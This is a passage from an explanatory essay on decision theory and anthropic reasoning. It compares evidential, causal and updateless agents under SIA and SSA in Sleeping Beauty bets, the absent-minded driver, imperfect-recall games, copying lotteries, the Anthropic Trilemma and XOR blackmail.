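| Briggs's | Evidential thirders | Waking bet | −$5 | $0 |
| Conitzer's rooms | Evidential halfers and thirders | Bet in white and black rooms | −3 | +1 |
| The two coins | Minimal-class halfers | Waking bet | −$8 | +$1 |

In every row the two values add up to the guaranteed loss, because a total that is the same in every world equals its average over worlds. At least one bet therefore has a negative value on Sunday, and the best policy is to refuse it. In Hitchcock's book, for example, Beauty takes the sweetened Sunday bet and refuses the other whenever she wakes.

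The same reasoning applies to Dutch books not yet devised. A plan that loses money in every possible world has negative expected value under any prior, while refusing every bet has an expected value of zero, so a plan that guarantees a loss can't have the highest expected value. A UDT agent is protected even if it first learns of the bets on waking.

Avoiding a sure loss is a modest achievement, because an agent can do it by refusing every bet, including the good ones. The Dutch books will also have little weight for someone who thinks that a loss judged from Sunday's standpoint gives Beauty no reason to refuse a bet once she is awake.

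### Betting for growth

All these calculations assume that Beauty maximises her expected winnings. In *Sleeping Kelly*, Abramowitz (2025) rejects this assumption. A coin toss that increases your wealth by 50% on heads and reduces it by 40% on tails has an expected gain of 5%, but one head and one tail together multiply your wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. If you keep staking everything, you will almost certainly end up with next to nothing. A bettor who reinvests her winnings should maximise the long-run growth rate of her wealth, a rule known as the Kelly criterion.

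Suppose that Beauty stakes a fraction b of her wealth on tails, at even odds, each time she wakes. Heads multiplies her wealth by 1 − b, and tails multiplies it by (1 + b)². Over many repetitions of the experiment, half of them with heads, her average multiplier per experiment is

√((1 − b)(1 + b)²)

which is highest at b = 1/3, where her wealth grows by about 9% per experiment. A thirder who considers a single awakening maximises (1 − b)^(1/3) × (1 + b)^(2/3), and also arrives at b = 1/3. Her plan on Sunday and her choice on waking therefore agree.

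Abramowitz then proves that such a thirder is safe from Dutch books if she accepts only bets that make her wealth grow. The proof is the one given above for Briggs's pairs, with multiplication in place of addition. Let S_H and S_T be the factors by which the Sunday bet multiplies her wealth on heads and tails, and W_H and W_T the factors for the waking bet. She accepts the Sunday bet only if S_H × S_T > 1 and the waking bet only if W_H × W_T² > 1. A sure loss would require both S_H × W_H < 1 and S_T × W_T² < 1. Multiplying the two conditions for a sure loss gives S_H × S_T × W_H × W_T² < 1, but multiplying the two conditions for acceptance gives the same product above 1, so she never accepts a pair of bets that guarantees a loss.

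A halfer who judges each awakening separately can face a guaranteed loss even if she maximises the growth of her wealth. She accepts a waking bet if W_H × W_T > 1, where W_H and W_T are the factors by which the bet multiplies her wealth on heads and tails. She therefore takes one that adds 50% to her wealth on heads and removes slightly less than a third on tails. Abramowitz combines it with a Sunday bet that doubles her wealth on tails and removes slightly more than a third on heads. She then loses a tiny amount on heads and about 11% on tails, where she makes the waking bet twice.

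The argument assumes that Beauty repeats the experiment indefinitely, carries her wealth from one run to the next, stakes fractions of it and faces the same bet at each awakening. If she went through the experiment only once, she would need another reason to maximise growth, such as utility that is logarithmic in money. Abramowitz also says that a rational Beauty would reject Hitchcock's nearly fair bets, because a long series of them leads to ruin. Whether she should reject them depends on her wealth. If she has $10,000, risking $15 at even odds reduces her growth by the equivalent of about one cent, and a slightly larger sweetener makes up for it.

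As when she maximised expected winnings, she is safe because she gives heads a probability of one third and counts each awakening once. An evidential thirder who maximises growth and counts both awakenings accepts a waking bet if W_H × W_T⁴ > 1. She would accept a bet that loses 31% of her wealth on heads and adds 10% at each awakening on tails, since 0.69 × 1.1⁴ is about 1.01. If she also takes a Sunday bet that adds 44% on heads and loses 18% on tails, she ends up a little under 1% poorer whichever way the coin lands.

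## When evidential choice and the best prior policy agree

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, devised a problem in which the agent's own policy determines how often it chooses, rather than a coin as in Sleeping Beauty. An agent that follows EDT in this problem can arrive at the policy that UDT recommends, but only if it uses the right rule for updating.

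### The absent-minded driver

A man in a bar is planning his drive home along a highway with two exits. The first exit leads somewhere disastrous, which is worth 0 to him. The second leads home, which is worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel, which is worth 1. The two intersections look alike, and he knows he is so absent-minded that at either one he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

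Suppose first that he can't randomise. Always exiting gets him 0 and always continuing gets him 1, so in the bar he plans to continue. That plan takes him through both intersections, so when he reaches one he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting now seems to be worth 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 4 = 2, so he wants to change his plan. But if his policy is to exit at intersections, he never reaches the second, so this must be the first, where exiting is worth 0. He has learned nothing since he left the bar, where he already knew he would reach an intersection, and his preferences haven't changed.

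If he can randomise, he does better. Let p be the probability that he continues at an intersection. He takes the first exit with probability 1 − p, gets home with probability p(1 − p), and reaches the motel with probability p². In the bar, the policy is worth

EU(p) = 0 × (1 − p) + 4 × p(1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p²

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3. A UDT agent follows the policy with this value of p, which is worth 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3. Piccione and Rubinstein note that randomising can beat every fixed plan only if the agent may face the same situation twice in one history, a result Isbell proved in 1957.

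### What the driver thinks at the intersection

Let α be the driver's probability that he is at the first intersection. If he now decides to continue with probability p, here and at any later intersection, he expects

α × (4p − 3p²) + (1 − α) × (4 − 3p)

The second bracket is his expected payoff at the second intersection, where he gets 4 if he exits and 1 if he doesn't. When α is above 3/7, the best choice is p = (7α − 3) / (6α).

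A thirder finds α by counting intersections. Every trip includes the first one and a fraction p of trips include the second, so α = 1/(1 + p). If he left the bar intending p = 2/3, α is 3/5. Keeping to the plan now seems worth 3/5 × 4/3 + 2/5 × 2 = 1.6, and switching to p = 1/3 seems worth 3/5 × 1 + 2/5 × 3 = 1.8, so he wants to switch. But if he continues with probability 1/3, his α should be 3/4, and then he prefers p = 1/2. He stops revising only when the policy he prefers is the one he used to calculate α. Putting α = 1/(1 + p) into the formula gives 6p = 7 − 3(1 + p), so p = 4/9. At the bar, that policy is worth 16/9 − 16/27 = 32/27, or about 1.19.

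This driver is evidential about the future but not about the past. He takes his choice to settle what he will do at the next intersection, while holding fixed his belief about whether he has already passed one. If his choice is evidence about the next intersection, though, it should also be evidence about the last. A thirder who lets α change with p compares values of

(2 × 4p(1 − p) + 2 × p²) / (1 + p) = (8p − 6p²) / (1 + p)

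The 2s appear because trips that end at home or at the motel contain two intersections. The expression is highest at p ≈ 0.53, which is worth about 1.28 when evaluated from the bar. That is an improvement but still less than 4/3, because the driver gives trips with two intersections double weight although each trip pays only once.

An evidential driver with halfer-style beliefs does find the best policy. He reaches at least one intersection on every trip, whatever he does there, so minimal-class SSA rules out no trips and each keeps the probability it had in the bar. His expected utility is again 4p − 3p², and he chooses p = 2/3. He too must let his belief about his location change with p. If he splits each trip's probability evenly between its intersections, α is 1 − p/2, and holding α fixed while varying p would lead him to p = 1/2. Piccione and Rubinstein held α fixed when they evaluated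 plans, so they thought halfer-style beliefs left the paradox in place.

A causal thirder takes his present choice to affect only the present intersection. Suppose he expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other one, so that α is 3/5. Then:

- exiting: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5
- continuing: 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

He is indifferent, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. For any p above 2/3 he would rather exit, and for any p below it he would rather continue, so 2/3 is the only policy he can settle on. But indifference also gives him no reason to randomise in exactly these proportions. The calculation shows that he can consistently follow the plan he made in the bar, but not how he would arrive at 2/3 without a plan.

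A causal halfer can't follow that plan. With α = 2/3, exiting is worth 4/3 and continuing is worth 5/3, so he continues too often.

| Driver | Probability of continuing | Value in the bar |
|---|---|---|
| UDT | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| EDT, halfer | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| CDT, thirder | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| CDT, halfer | 0.74 | 1.32 |
| EDT, thirder, location belief changes with the choice | 0.53 | 1.28 |
| EDT, thirder, location belief held fixed | 4/9 | 1.19 |

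The two successful combinations are the ones Briggs found safe from Dutch books. A choice from *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) shows the same pattern without randomising. At each awakening, Sleeping Beauty picks Left or Right. Left pays 5 if the coin landed heads, and Right pays 2 at each of the two awakenings if it landed tails. On Sunday, always picking Left is worth 1/2 × 5 = 2.5 and always picking Right is worth 1/2 × 4 = 2. An evidential thirder compares 1/3 × 5 with 2/3 × 4 and picks Right, the worse policy. If Left paid 3 instead of 5, Right would be the better policy, but a causal halfer would compare 1/2 × 3 with 1/2 × 2 and pick Left.

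### Why the two combinations work

Oesterheld and Conitzer proved in 2022 that these results hold well beyond the driver's problem. In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023), Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues restate and reprove them for any finite problem in which a single agent may forget what it knew. They call the two belief rules generalized thirding (SIA) and generalized double halving (minimal-class SSA).

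Their definitions of the two decision theories are narrower than the usual ones. When an EDT agent considers acting differently, it assumes that it acts differently at every point where it has the same evidence, and nowhere else. A CDT agent assumes that it acts differently only at the present point. A policy is stable for a combination of decision theory and belief rule if an agent that expects to follow the policy never prefers to do something else in any situation it reaches. The results are then:

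- Every ex ante optimal policy is stable for EDT with minimal-class SSA.
- Every policy that is stable for EDT with minimal-class SSA is also stable for CDT with SIA.

The first follows from a short calculation. Let R be the probability that the agent has evidence x at least once. Minimal-class SSA excludes the histories without x and divides the probabilities of the rest by R, so the agent's expected utility on seeing x is

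EU(π | x) = (1/R) × Σ P(h | π) · U(h)

where the sum runs over the histories h that contain x. What the agent does on seeing x can't change R, because R depends only on what happens before x first occurs. It can't change the histories without x either. So whichever response to x maximises this sum also maximises the prior expected utility, given what the policy does elsewhere.

The highway case illustrates the second result. For any p, a causal thirder thinks continuing is better than exiting by (4 − 6p) / (1 + p). Multiplying this by the expected number of intersections, 1 + p, gives 4 − 6p, the slope of the prior expected utility. In general, a causal thirder's expected utility for an action, multiplied by the expected number of times she faces the situation, is the rate at which the prior expected utility rises as she makes that action more probable. If no change of policy would improve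 the prior expected utility, no small change would, so she has no reason to depart from the policy.

In this framework, the combinations differ only when a situation can recur within a single history. If the agent never has the same evidence twice in one history, thirders and halfers have the same beliefs, and EDT and CDT lead to the same choices.

### Stable policies and best policies

A stable policy need not be the best one. Tewolde and colleagues describe a game in which the agent faces two kinds of situation. In the first, it chooses L, C or R, and may have to choose again without remembering that it already has. In the second, it chooses X or Y. If l, r and x are the probabilities of L, R and X, the policy is worth 5 · l · r · x + r · (1 − x).

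| Policy | Prior expected utility | Stable for EDT with minimal-class SSA | Stable for CDT with SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, then X | 0 | no | yes |
| R, then Y | 1 | yes | yes |
| L or R with even chances, then X | 1.25 | yes | yes |

The agent gets the payoff of 5 only if it chooses L once and R once. A causal agent that expects always to choose C can't get this payoff by deviating once, so it keeps choosing C and gets nothing. An evidential agent sees that it could mix L and R at both points, so it stops choosing C. But even an evidential agent can get stuck at "R, then Y", because it would have to change its response to both kinds of situation to do better, and it considers only one kind at a time.

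Tewolde and colleagues compare this agent to a team whose members share a goal and each handle one situation. No member can improve the result alone, though they could improve it together. UDT avoids this problem because it compares whole policies, which is also how Dai's two numbered copies chose different letters. When there is only one kind of situation, as on the highway, an evidential agent with minimal-class beliefs can't get stuck this way, because its response to that situation is its whole policy.

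Comparing whole policies can be computationally demanding. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collects what is known about how hard each task is for a single agent. The fine-precision column allows an error that shrinks exponentially as the problem grows, and the moderate-precision column allows a larger error.

| Task | Fine precision | Moderate precision |
|---|---|---|
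| Decide whether some policy reaches a given value | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Find a policy stable for EDT with minimal-class SSA | PLS-complete | polynomial time |
| Find a policy stable for CDT with SIA | CLS-complete | polynomial time |

Nobody knows an efficient method for solving NP-complete problems, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. PLS is a class of problems that an algorithm can solve through repeated local improvements, though it may need an enormous number of them. CLS is a smaller class within PLS. The efficient methods for EDT require a fixed limit on the number of actions in each situation. Without that limit, even a problem with only one kind of situation can be hard, because the evidentially stable policies are then exactly the best ones.

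The best policy can be hard to find because expected utility can depend on the policy in complicated ways. For the driver it was a simple quadratic, but with more situations and actions it becomes a polynomial in many variables, and Tewolde and colleagues show that any polynomial can arise in this way. A causal thirder can look for a stable policy by following the slope upward until it levels off, much as programmers train neural networks. She may end up at a local maximum well below the best policy, or even on a flat stretch, as with C above. Looking for the best stable policy doesn't avoid the problem, because it is NP-hard to decide whether any stable policy reaches a given value. An agent with limited time might therefore have to settle for a stable policy, which is a practical reason to study such policies but doesn't show that they are as good as the best one.

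With several players, there may be no set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others'. In a penalty shoot-out that Tewolde and colleagues describe, the shooter picks a side before the whistle and again just before the kick, having forgotten the first pick, and scores only if the two picks match. If she chooses at random both times, her picks often differ, so she would rather commit to one side, but then the goalkeeper jumps that way. A weaker, causal kind of stability requires only that each of an agent's selves does best taking the others' behaviour as given. In *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) extend this to games with many players and prove that every finite game has an outcome that is stable in this sense.

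### When copies match only partly

Anthony DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* gives two conditions for EDT to agree with the best prior policy, assuming minimal-class SSA. Others must share the agent's evidence exactly when they share its choice, and the agent must value their payoffs as much as its own. The framework of Tewolde and colleagues builds in both conditions, because when the agent changes its action, the action changes at all points with the same evidence and at no others, and a single utility covers the whole history.

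People can choose alike without having the same evidence. Beauty does so in Conitzer's white and black rooms, where even an evidential agent with minimal-class beliefs loses money. In DiGiovanni's bet on the red jackets, people have the same evidence but may not choose alike. The bet wins $(1 + C) on heads, when one person in ten has a red jacket, and loses $1 on tails, when all ten do. The ten have the same thoughts about the bet, but unconscious differences might still lead them to decide differently.

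Let d be how much more probable it is that each of the others accepts if you accept than if you refuse, and suppose that you care about their winnings as much as your own. On tails, your accepting then goes with 1 + 9d acceptances in expectation. An evidential agent using minimal-class SSA stays at one half and calculates

1/2 × (1 + C) − 1/2 × (1 + 9d)

so it accepts if C is above 9d. An evidential agent using SIA gives heads a probability of 1/11 and calculates

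1/11 × (1 + C) − 10/11 × (1 + 9d)

so it accepts if C is above 9 + 90d. By the prior, the right limit is 9 for every value of d. Somebody in a red jacket loses on tails ten times as often as somebody in a red jacket wins on heads, and this is as true of the extra acceptances that go with yours as of your own.

| d | Limit with minimal-class SSA | Limit with SIA | Limit by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
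| 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 18 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 54 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 8.1 | 90 | 9 |
| 1 | 9 | 99 | 9 |

When d = 0.5 and C = 6, the agent that doesn't update expects to gain 75 cents by accepting. But judged beforehand, a policy of accepting has an expected value of 1/20 × 7 − 1/2 for each person, a loss of 15 cents, so the agent that updates by SIA does better by refusing. At C = 20, the agent that doesn't update does better, because the policy is now worth an expected 55 cents to each person and the agent that updates still refuses.

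If d is between 0 and 1, the copies supply only part of the weight that an update would have. Caring less about the others has the same effect as lowering d. If you give their winnings a weight c relative to your own, cd replaces d in both formulas. SIA therefore gives the right limit only if cd is 0, and minimal-class SSA only if cd is 1.

How much this matters depends on what the copies are. Ten runs of the same program on the same input would have d = 1, unless the program randomises. For ten human beings who have merely had the same thoughts, 1 is surely too high. A belief rule tuned to each value of d and c would make one's opinion about a coin depend on how strongly one's choices correlate with other people's, and on how much one cares about them, which DiGiovanni finds bizarre. UDT needs no such tuning, because d changes the stakes in its calculation but not the limit on C.

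### Treating a predictor as a copy

In the counterfactual mugging, too, Omega's forecast on heads matches what the agent would do if asked for $100, but nobody in that world has heard that the coin landed tails. An EDT agent who has heard this therefore ignores the forecast when deciding whether to pay. This changes if Omega makes the forecast by simulating the agent being asked. The simulated agent also hears that the coin landed tails, so the real agent can't be sure that it did.

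Cooper and colleagues investigate how far this idea can go by looking for beliefs about one's location that would let even a causal agent follow the ex ante optimal policy. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that it is real or that it is the predictor's simulation. If it is the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the box. If it is real, one-boxing costs $1000. One-boxing is therefore better by 1/2 × 1,000,000 − 1/2 × 1000 = $499,500, provided the simulated agent cares about the real agent's money.

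With the predictor who is right 75% of the time, there is a simulation only if the predictor's own coin lands tails. A thirder gives a probability of 1/3 to being the simulation, so one-boxing is better by

1/3 × 1,000,000 − 2/3 × 1000 ≈ $332,667

Under the prior, one-boxing is better by $499,000. This matches the relation between a causal thirder's reasoning and the prior, since the agent faces the choice 1.5 times on average and 1.5 × $332,667 is $499,000.

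A causal halfer gives the simulation a probability of 1/4 and still one-boxes. To separate the combinations, one can raise the amount in the transparent box. Working out the comparison for each gives the largest amount at which the agent leaves it behind:

| | Halfer | Thirder |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | $333,333 | $500,000 |
| EDT | $500,000 | $666,667 |

By the prior, one-boxing is worth $750,000 and two-boxing is worth $250,000 plus the amount in the transparent box, so one-boxing is better as long as that amount is below $500,000. The two combinations that give the same limit are the two that matched the prior in the highway case.

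Causal and evidential agents also agree with UDT in the mugging if Omega simulates the agent on heads and asks the real agent on tails. There is then one instance on each side, so every belief rule gives each a probability of 1/2, and paying is worth $4,950 to either kind of agent, the same as under the prior. If Omega relied on a personality test instead, an agent certain that it was real would refuse, while a UDT agent would still pay. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify with the prediction even then, on the grounds that something bound to act exactly as it does should count as a copy, but this is much harder to accept for a personality test than for a simulation.

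Many things that depend on an agent's policy don't simply copy it, and most of the paper concerns these. In one example, Dorothea plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against her twin Theodora, who has to choose on two awakenings with no memory between them. Theodora counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both twins cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she expects Theodora to cooperate at each awakening with probability

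F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

This would happen if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea each time she woke, then followed the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite otherwise. A thirder in Dorothea's place counts six simulations and one real Dorothea, so she assigns probability 1/7 to being real.

A causal thirder with these beliefs has three stable policies: defecting for certain, cooperating with probability 0.36, and cooperating with probability 0.88. The prior expected utility is 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)², which is about 2.08, 1.68 and 2.19 for the three policies. The stable policies include both the best of all policies, at 0.88, and the worst, at 0.36, because the slope of the prior expected utility is zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum.

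Cooper and colleagues prove that the method works in this way whenever one can write the dependence as a function of a fixed number of actions, each drawn independently from the agent's policy. This is possible exactly when the dependence is a polynomial that one can write without negative coefficients. If the dependence is merely continuous, models with more and more simulations approximate it, and some sequence of their stable policies approaches the ex ante optimal ones. If it is differentiable (has a definite slope everywhere), the agent does not need simulations. It weights its probability of being each dependent part of the world to reproduce how that part responds to small changes in its policy. Cooper and colleagues call this generalised generalised thirding, and show that every ex ante optimal policy is stable for a causal agent that uses it.

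The resulting beliefs are arbitrary, since different beliefs can justify the same policy. In a second version of the twins' dilemma, a drug makes Dorothea choose at random with probability 0.2, and Theodora's chance of cooperating on both awakenings equals the drugged Dorothea's chance of cooperating. The best policy is to cooperate for certain. Cooper and colleagues justify it with two different sets of beliefs, one giving Dorothea a probability of 1/3 of being herself and the other a probability of 1/6. Even with literal simulations, adding some whose output nobody uses changes the probability of being real but not the stable policies. These probabilities look more like weights that make a causal calculation match the calculation from the prior than like opinions about where one is, although Cooper and colleagues wanted to find beliefs that justify the policy, not just the policy itself.

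The beliefs may also have to conflict with what the agent sees. If the twins wear shoes of different colours, Dorothea can look down and know that she isn't Theodora. If she is a causal agent and acts on that knowledge, she defects. Cooper and colleagues therefore allow an agent to give some probability to being something that wouldn't naturally have its observations.

Their method has two limits. First, once their policies are fixed, the dependent parts of the world must randomise independently each time they act. Two copies that draw on the same list of random numbers would violate this requirement, and Cooper and colleagues show that they can't drop it. Second, the method fails if the dependence can jump, as it would if a predictor treated even the slightest chance of two-boxing like certain two-boxing. They prove that for some problem with a jump, no acceptable beliefs about location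 make the ex ante optimal policy stable for a causal agent. Acceptable beliefs give some probability to being any exact copy that might exist, give no probability to situations that can't arise, and treat an exact copy's action as following the agent's own. Jumps don't create this problem for an agent that chooses its policy directly from the prior, since it compares the values of whole policies and doesn't need a slope.

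## What an action reveals about where you are

An action's revealing effect, or news value, is the change in an agent's beliefs when it learns that it takes that action. An action can reveal a fact settled long ago, such as whether the agent has a certain gene. It can reveal what the agent's copies do. It can also reveal which observer the agent is, or which world it is in, if the number of observers who share its evidence depends on how it acts. EDT combines all of this into a single expected utility, so it can be hard to tell which kind of news led to a recommendation.

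One example contains all three. Suppose you can press a button that takes $2 from your favourite charity and gives $3 to your twin's. You care only about how much money your charity gets. In another room, your twin has the same choice with the charities swapped. She knows which twin she is and is certain to choose as you do. Your grandmother may have left your charity $100 in her will. Generosity runs in your family, so the probability that she did is 60% if you press and 40% if you don't. If she left the money and you press, researchers will later wake a duplicate of you, who has exactly the evidence you have now, in front of a button that does nothing.

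An EDT agent that updates by SIA compares pressing with not pressing as follows:

| What pressing does or reveals | Change in your charity's expected money |
|---|---|
| Your press costs your charity $2 | −$2 |
| Your twin presses too, which brings in $3 | +$3 |
| The probability of the bequest rises from 40% to 60% | +$20 |
| Counting the duplicate raises it from 60% to 75% | +$15 |
| Total | +$36 |

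The 75% comes from the SIA update. Two observers have your evidence if your grandmother left the money and one does if she didn't, which gives 0.6 × 2 / (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1) = 0.75. A CDT agent counts only the cost of pressing the button, so it doesn't press it.

One can separate these parts for any two actions a and b by rearranging the evidential formula:

EU(a | x) − EU(b | x) = Σ P(w | x, b) · [U(w, a) − U(w, b)] + Σ [P(w | x, a) − P(w | x, b)] · U(w, a)

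The first sum measures the effect within each world of the agent and its copies doing a instead of b, which is worth $1 here. The second measures the effect of moving probability between worlds, which is worth $35. The probabilities can change in two ways, because P(w | x, a) is proportional to P(w | a) × L(w, a), where L is the likelihood that the update rule assigns to the agent's evidence. P(w | a) reflects what the action reveals about settled facts, and L(w, a) reflects what it reveals about the agent's location.

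### Genes, cravings and chocolate

The classic case of news about a settled fact is the smoking lesion, the earlier example in which a gene causes both a desire to smoke and cancer. In that example, smoking added 1 unit of pleasure and the bad news about cancer subtracted 6. *Egan and Agents* discusses a gentler version by the philosopher Huw Price. Coco loves chocolate and suffers from migraines. A bodily state that precedes migraines also makes people eat chocolate, but the chocolate doesn't cause the headache. Most people would tell Coco to eat it. EDT seems to imply that he should abstain, because eating it would be a sign that a migraine is coming. *Egan and Agents* reports David Lewis's objection that this is "the ostrich's useless policy of managing the news".

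The usual evidential reply, known as the tickle defence, is that a smoker who feels the craving already has the evidence of cancer risk that smoking would give her. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, attribute this reply to the philosopher Ellery Eells. The smoker gives cancer a probability of 0.8 whether or not she smokes, so smoking is worth −7 and abstaining −8, and she smokes. The defence works if the gene influences her choice only through something she can notice.

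Noticing how you feel before you act doesn't remove the evidence your action gives about where you are. Suppose you notice how generous you feel, and this sets the probability of your grandmother's bequest at 60% whether or not you press, leaving the duplicate aside. The $20 disappears from the table, but pressing still raises the probability to 75% because of the duplicate.

*Egan and Agents* proposes a different repair. Coco should give the pre-migraine state the same probability under both options, because he knows in advance that one of the two hypothetical choices he compares must give him misleading evidence about his state. He then eats the chocolate, since he does better by eating it whether or not he is in that state. This handles Coco well, but your twin's choice is also causally independent of yours. Treating it the same way would remove the $3 along with the $20, and the repaired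 theory takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Someone who adopted EDT because of such cases would lose their reason for adopting it.

### The lottery with copying

Finnveden's lottery example isolates what an action reveals about the agent's location. He posted it under Christiano's essay *EDT with updating double counts*, apparently in January 2026. An agent cares only about how much money a certain charity receives. It has $10, which it can donate immediately or spend on a ticket with a 1% chance of winning $100. It can also cheaply make up to 1,000 copies of itself in any state of mind it chooses.

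The agent considers a plan called "buy and copy". It would buy the ticket and make no copies if it lost. If it won, it would donate the $100 and then make 1,000 copies of itself in its current state of mind, considering whether to commit to this plan. Under the prior, the plan gives the charity an expected 0.01 × $100 = $1, while an immediate donation would give it $10.

Under SIA, what matters is how many observers have the agent's present evidence if it adopts the plan. There are 1,001 of them if the ticket wins and one if it loses, so the probability of a win is

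(0.01 × 1,001) / (0.01 × 1,001 + 0.99 × 1) = 10.01 / 11 = 0.91

The agent therefore values the plan at about $91 and spends the $10 on a ticket. It reasons that if it adopts the plan, it is probably one of the copies, which exist only where the ticket has already won. Yet the ticket still wins only one time in a hundred. With exactly 10 copies, the plan would seem to be worth $10, the same as donating, so the agent buys the ticket if there would be more than 10.

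This error differs from the double counting in the calculator bet, because the charity receives $100 once, however many copies exist, and the number of copies affects only the agent's probability update. But the agent's choice determines that number, so the agent can make a win look more probable by planning to create more copies after a win.

A causal agent that updates by SIA doesn't buy the ticket. If it expects to follow the plan, it thinks there is a 1 in 11 chance that it is the original, because the expected number of observers with its evidence is 11 and one of them is the original. Only the original can affect the charity, and its ticket has a 1% chance of winning. So committing to the plan loses an expected $9 if the agent is the original and makes no difference if it is a copy.

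An agent can avoid the effect and keep EDT by using minimal-class SSA. Whether the ticket wins or loses, somebody has the agent's evidence, so both likelihoods are 1, the probability of winning stays at 1%, and the plan is worth $1. Under widest-class SSA, the result depends on how many other observers exist. If the agent and its copies are the only observers, the probability is also 1%. The plan seems to be worth about $48 with 100 other observers in each world, and about $91 with a million.

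Minimal-class SSA's protection is fragile, for the same reason as in Conitzer's white and black rooms. Suppose the agent sees a random number from 1 to 1,001 before it decides, and that a winner shows each of its copies a different one of the remaining numbers. An agent that sees 17 knows that somebody is certain to see that number if the ticket wins, but that the chance is only 1 in 1,001 if it loses. If the agent expects to make the same choice whatever number it sees, minimal-class SSA now gives winning a probability of 0.91, just as SIA did. A later addition to Finnveden's comment says that a similar scheme works against EDT with SSA, and credits Vivek Hebbar with creating it by combining the lottery and a Dutch book.

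### Anticipating a win, and waiting for a deer

In *The Anthropic Trilemma*, Yudkowsky describes an older lottery of this kind and asks what the agent should expect to experience. You are a computer program, and you buy a ticket with a one in a billion chance of winning. Your computer suspends you before the draw. If you win, it makes a trillion copies of you, wakes them for ten seconds so that they experience winning, and then merges them into one. If you lose, it wakes you without making copies.

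If each copy counts equally, the trillion winners outweigh the billion-to-one odds by a factor of a thousand, so you should be about 99.9% confident that you will find yourself a winner five seconds after waking. After fifteen seconds, when the copies have merged, there is only one winner to count and your confidence should be one in a billion. But a winner at five seconds will still be a winner at fifteen, so these two expectations conflict with the ordinary rule that

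P(win at 15) = P(win at 15 | win at 5) × P(win at 5) + P(win at 15 | no win at 5) × P(no win at 5)

One response is to keep the rule and accept that you can make yourself experience winning the lottery by copying yourself. Another is to keep both expectations and give up the rule. Yudkowsky also considers denying that there is any fact about what "you" will experience next. On that view, it makes no more sense to anticipate being yourself in five seconds than to anticipate being Britney Spears. None of these responses is comfortable, and Yudkowsky was reluctant to accept either of the last two.

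*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* cites the trilemma as an example of "managing the anthropic news", but an EDT agent wouldn't necessarily buy the ticket. The trillion copies know they have won, so their evidence differs from that of someone still deciding. Only one observer has the agent's evidence at the moment of purchase, so even SIA leaves the chance of winning at one in a billion. The copies would change this probability only if they woke without knowing the result, or in the state of mind the agent was in when it bought the ticket, as in Finnveden's version.

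An agent can also make decisions about such a lottery without settling what to anticipate. *Revisiting the anthropic trilemma I* examines which trades someone who averages over copies would accept. With a one in a million chance of winning and a trillion copies, this person wouldn't give up a chocolate bar now so that one of the copies could have two. The trade is worth only 2 × 1/1,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000,000 of a bar to them. Even two bars for every copy would be worth only two millionths of a bar, because making more copies changes neither the average nor the odds of winning. A commenter on *On the anthropic trilemma* concluded more generally that anthropic reasoning cannot exist apart from a decision theory, because nothing else constrains it, and wrote that this idea led to UDT's approach to anthropics.

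The philosopher Nick Bostrom's Adam and Eve cases, from his book *Anthropic Bias* (2002), are a version of the lottery for widest-class SSA. Adam and Eve are the first two humans, and they know that if they have a child they will have billions of descendants. Adam wants a deer for dinner but doesn't want to hunt, so the couple firmly resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave.

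Suppose the chance of such a deer is one in a million, and that there will be two billion people in all if Adam and Eve have a child. Adam is one of two people if the deer comes and one of two billion if it doesn't, so the likelihoods are 1/2 and 1/2,000,000,000. This ratio of a billion to one, multiplied by the prior odds, gives odds of about a thousand to one that the deer will come. An EDT agent in Adam's place would make the resolution, because the deer is almost certain to come if he makes it and very unlikely to come if he doesn't. Bostrom denied that this would give Adam any causal power over deer, and proposed a version of SSA with narrower reference classes that can avoid the result.

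SIA causes no trouble here because there is one Adam whether or not the deer comes. In Finnveden's lottery, the agent adds observers who share its evidence if it is in the world it wants to be in. Adam instead threatens that if he is in the world he wants to avoid, he will add observers who don't share his evidence.

| Update rule | Value of "buy and copy" | Adam's probability that the deer comes |
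|---|---|---|
| SIA | $91 | one in a million |
| Widest-class SSA | $1 to $91, depending on who else exists | 99.9% |
| Minimal-class SSA | $1 | one in a million |

### The termite letter

A commenter on Finnveden's Shortform agreed that "buy and copy" is a bad plan, but blamed EDT's tendency to manage the news rather than its combination with anthropic updating. Another commenter asked whether EDT ever manages the news for any reason other than anthropic updating. The first replied that any EDT agent does so by definition, and mentioned XOR blackmail as another vivid case. Isaacs and Levinstein credit that case to Soares and Fallenstein.

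In the usual version of XOR blackmail, you have heard a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. You think there is a 1% chance that the rumour is true. You then receive a letter from an honest predictor who knows whether you have termites and can foresee perfectly what you will do. According to the letter, the predictor sends it only if exactly one of these is true: you have termites, or you will pay the predictor $1,000 on reading it. "XOR" is short for "exclusive or", which means one or the other but not both.

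After reading the letter, an EDT agent pays, because it reasons that it has no termites and loses only $1,000 if it pays, but has termites and loses $1,000,000 if it refuses.

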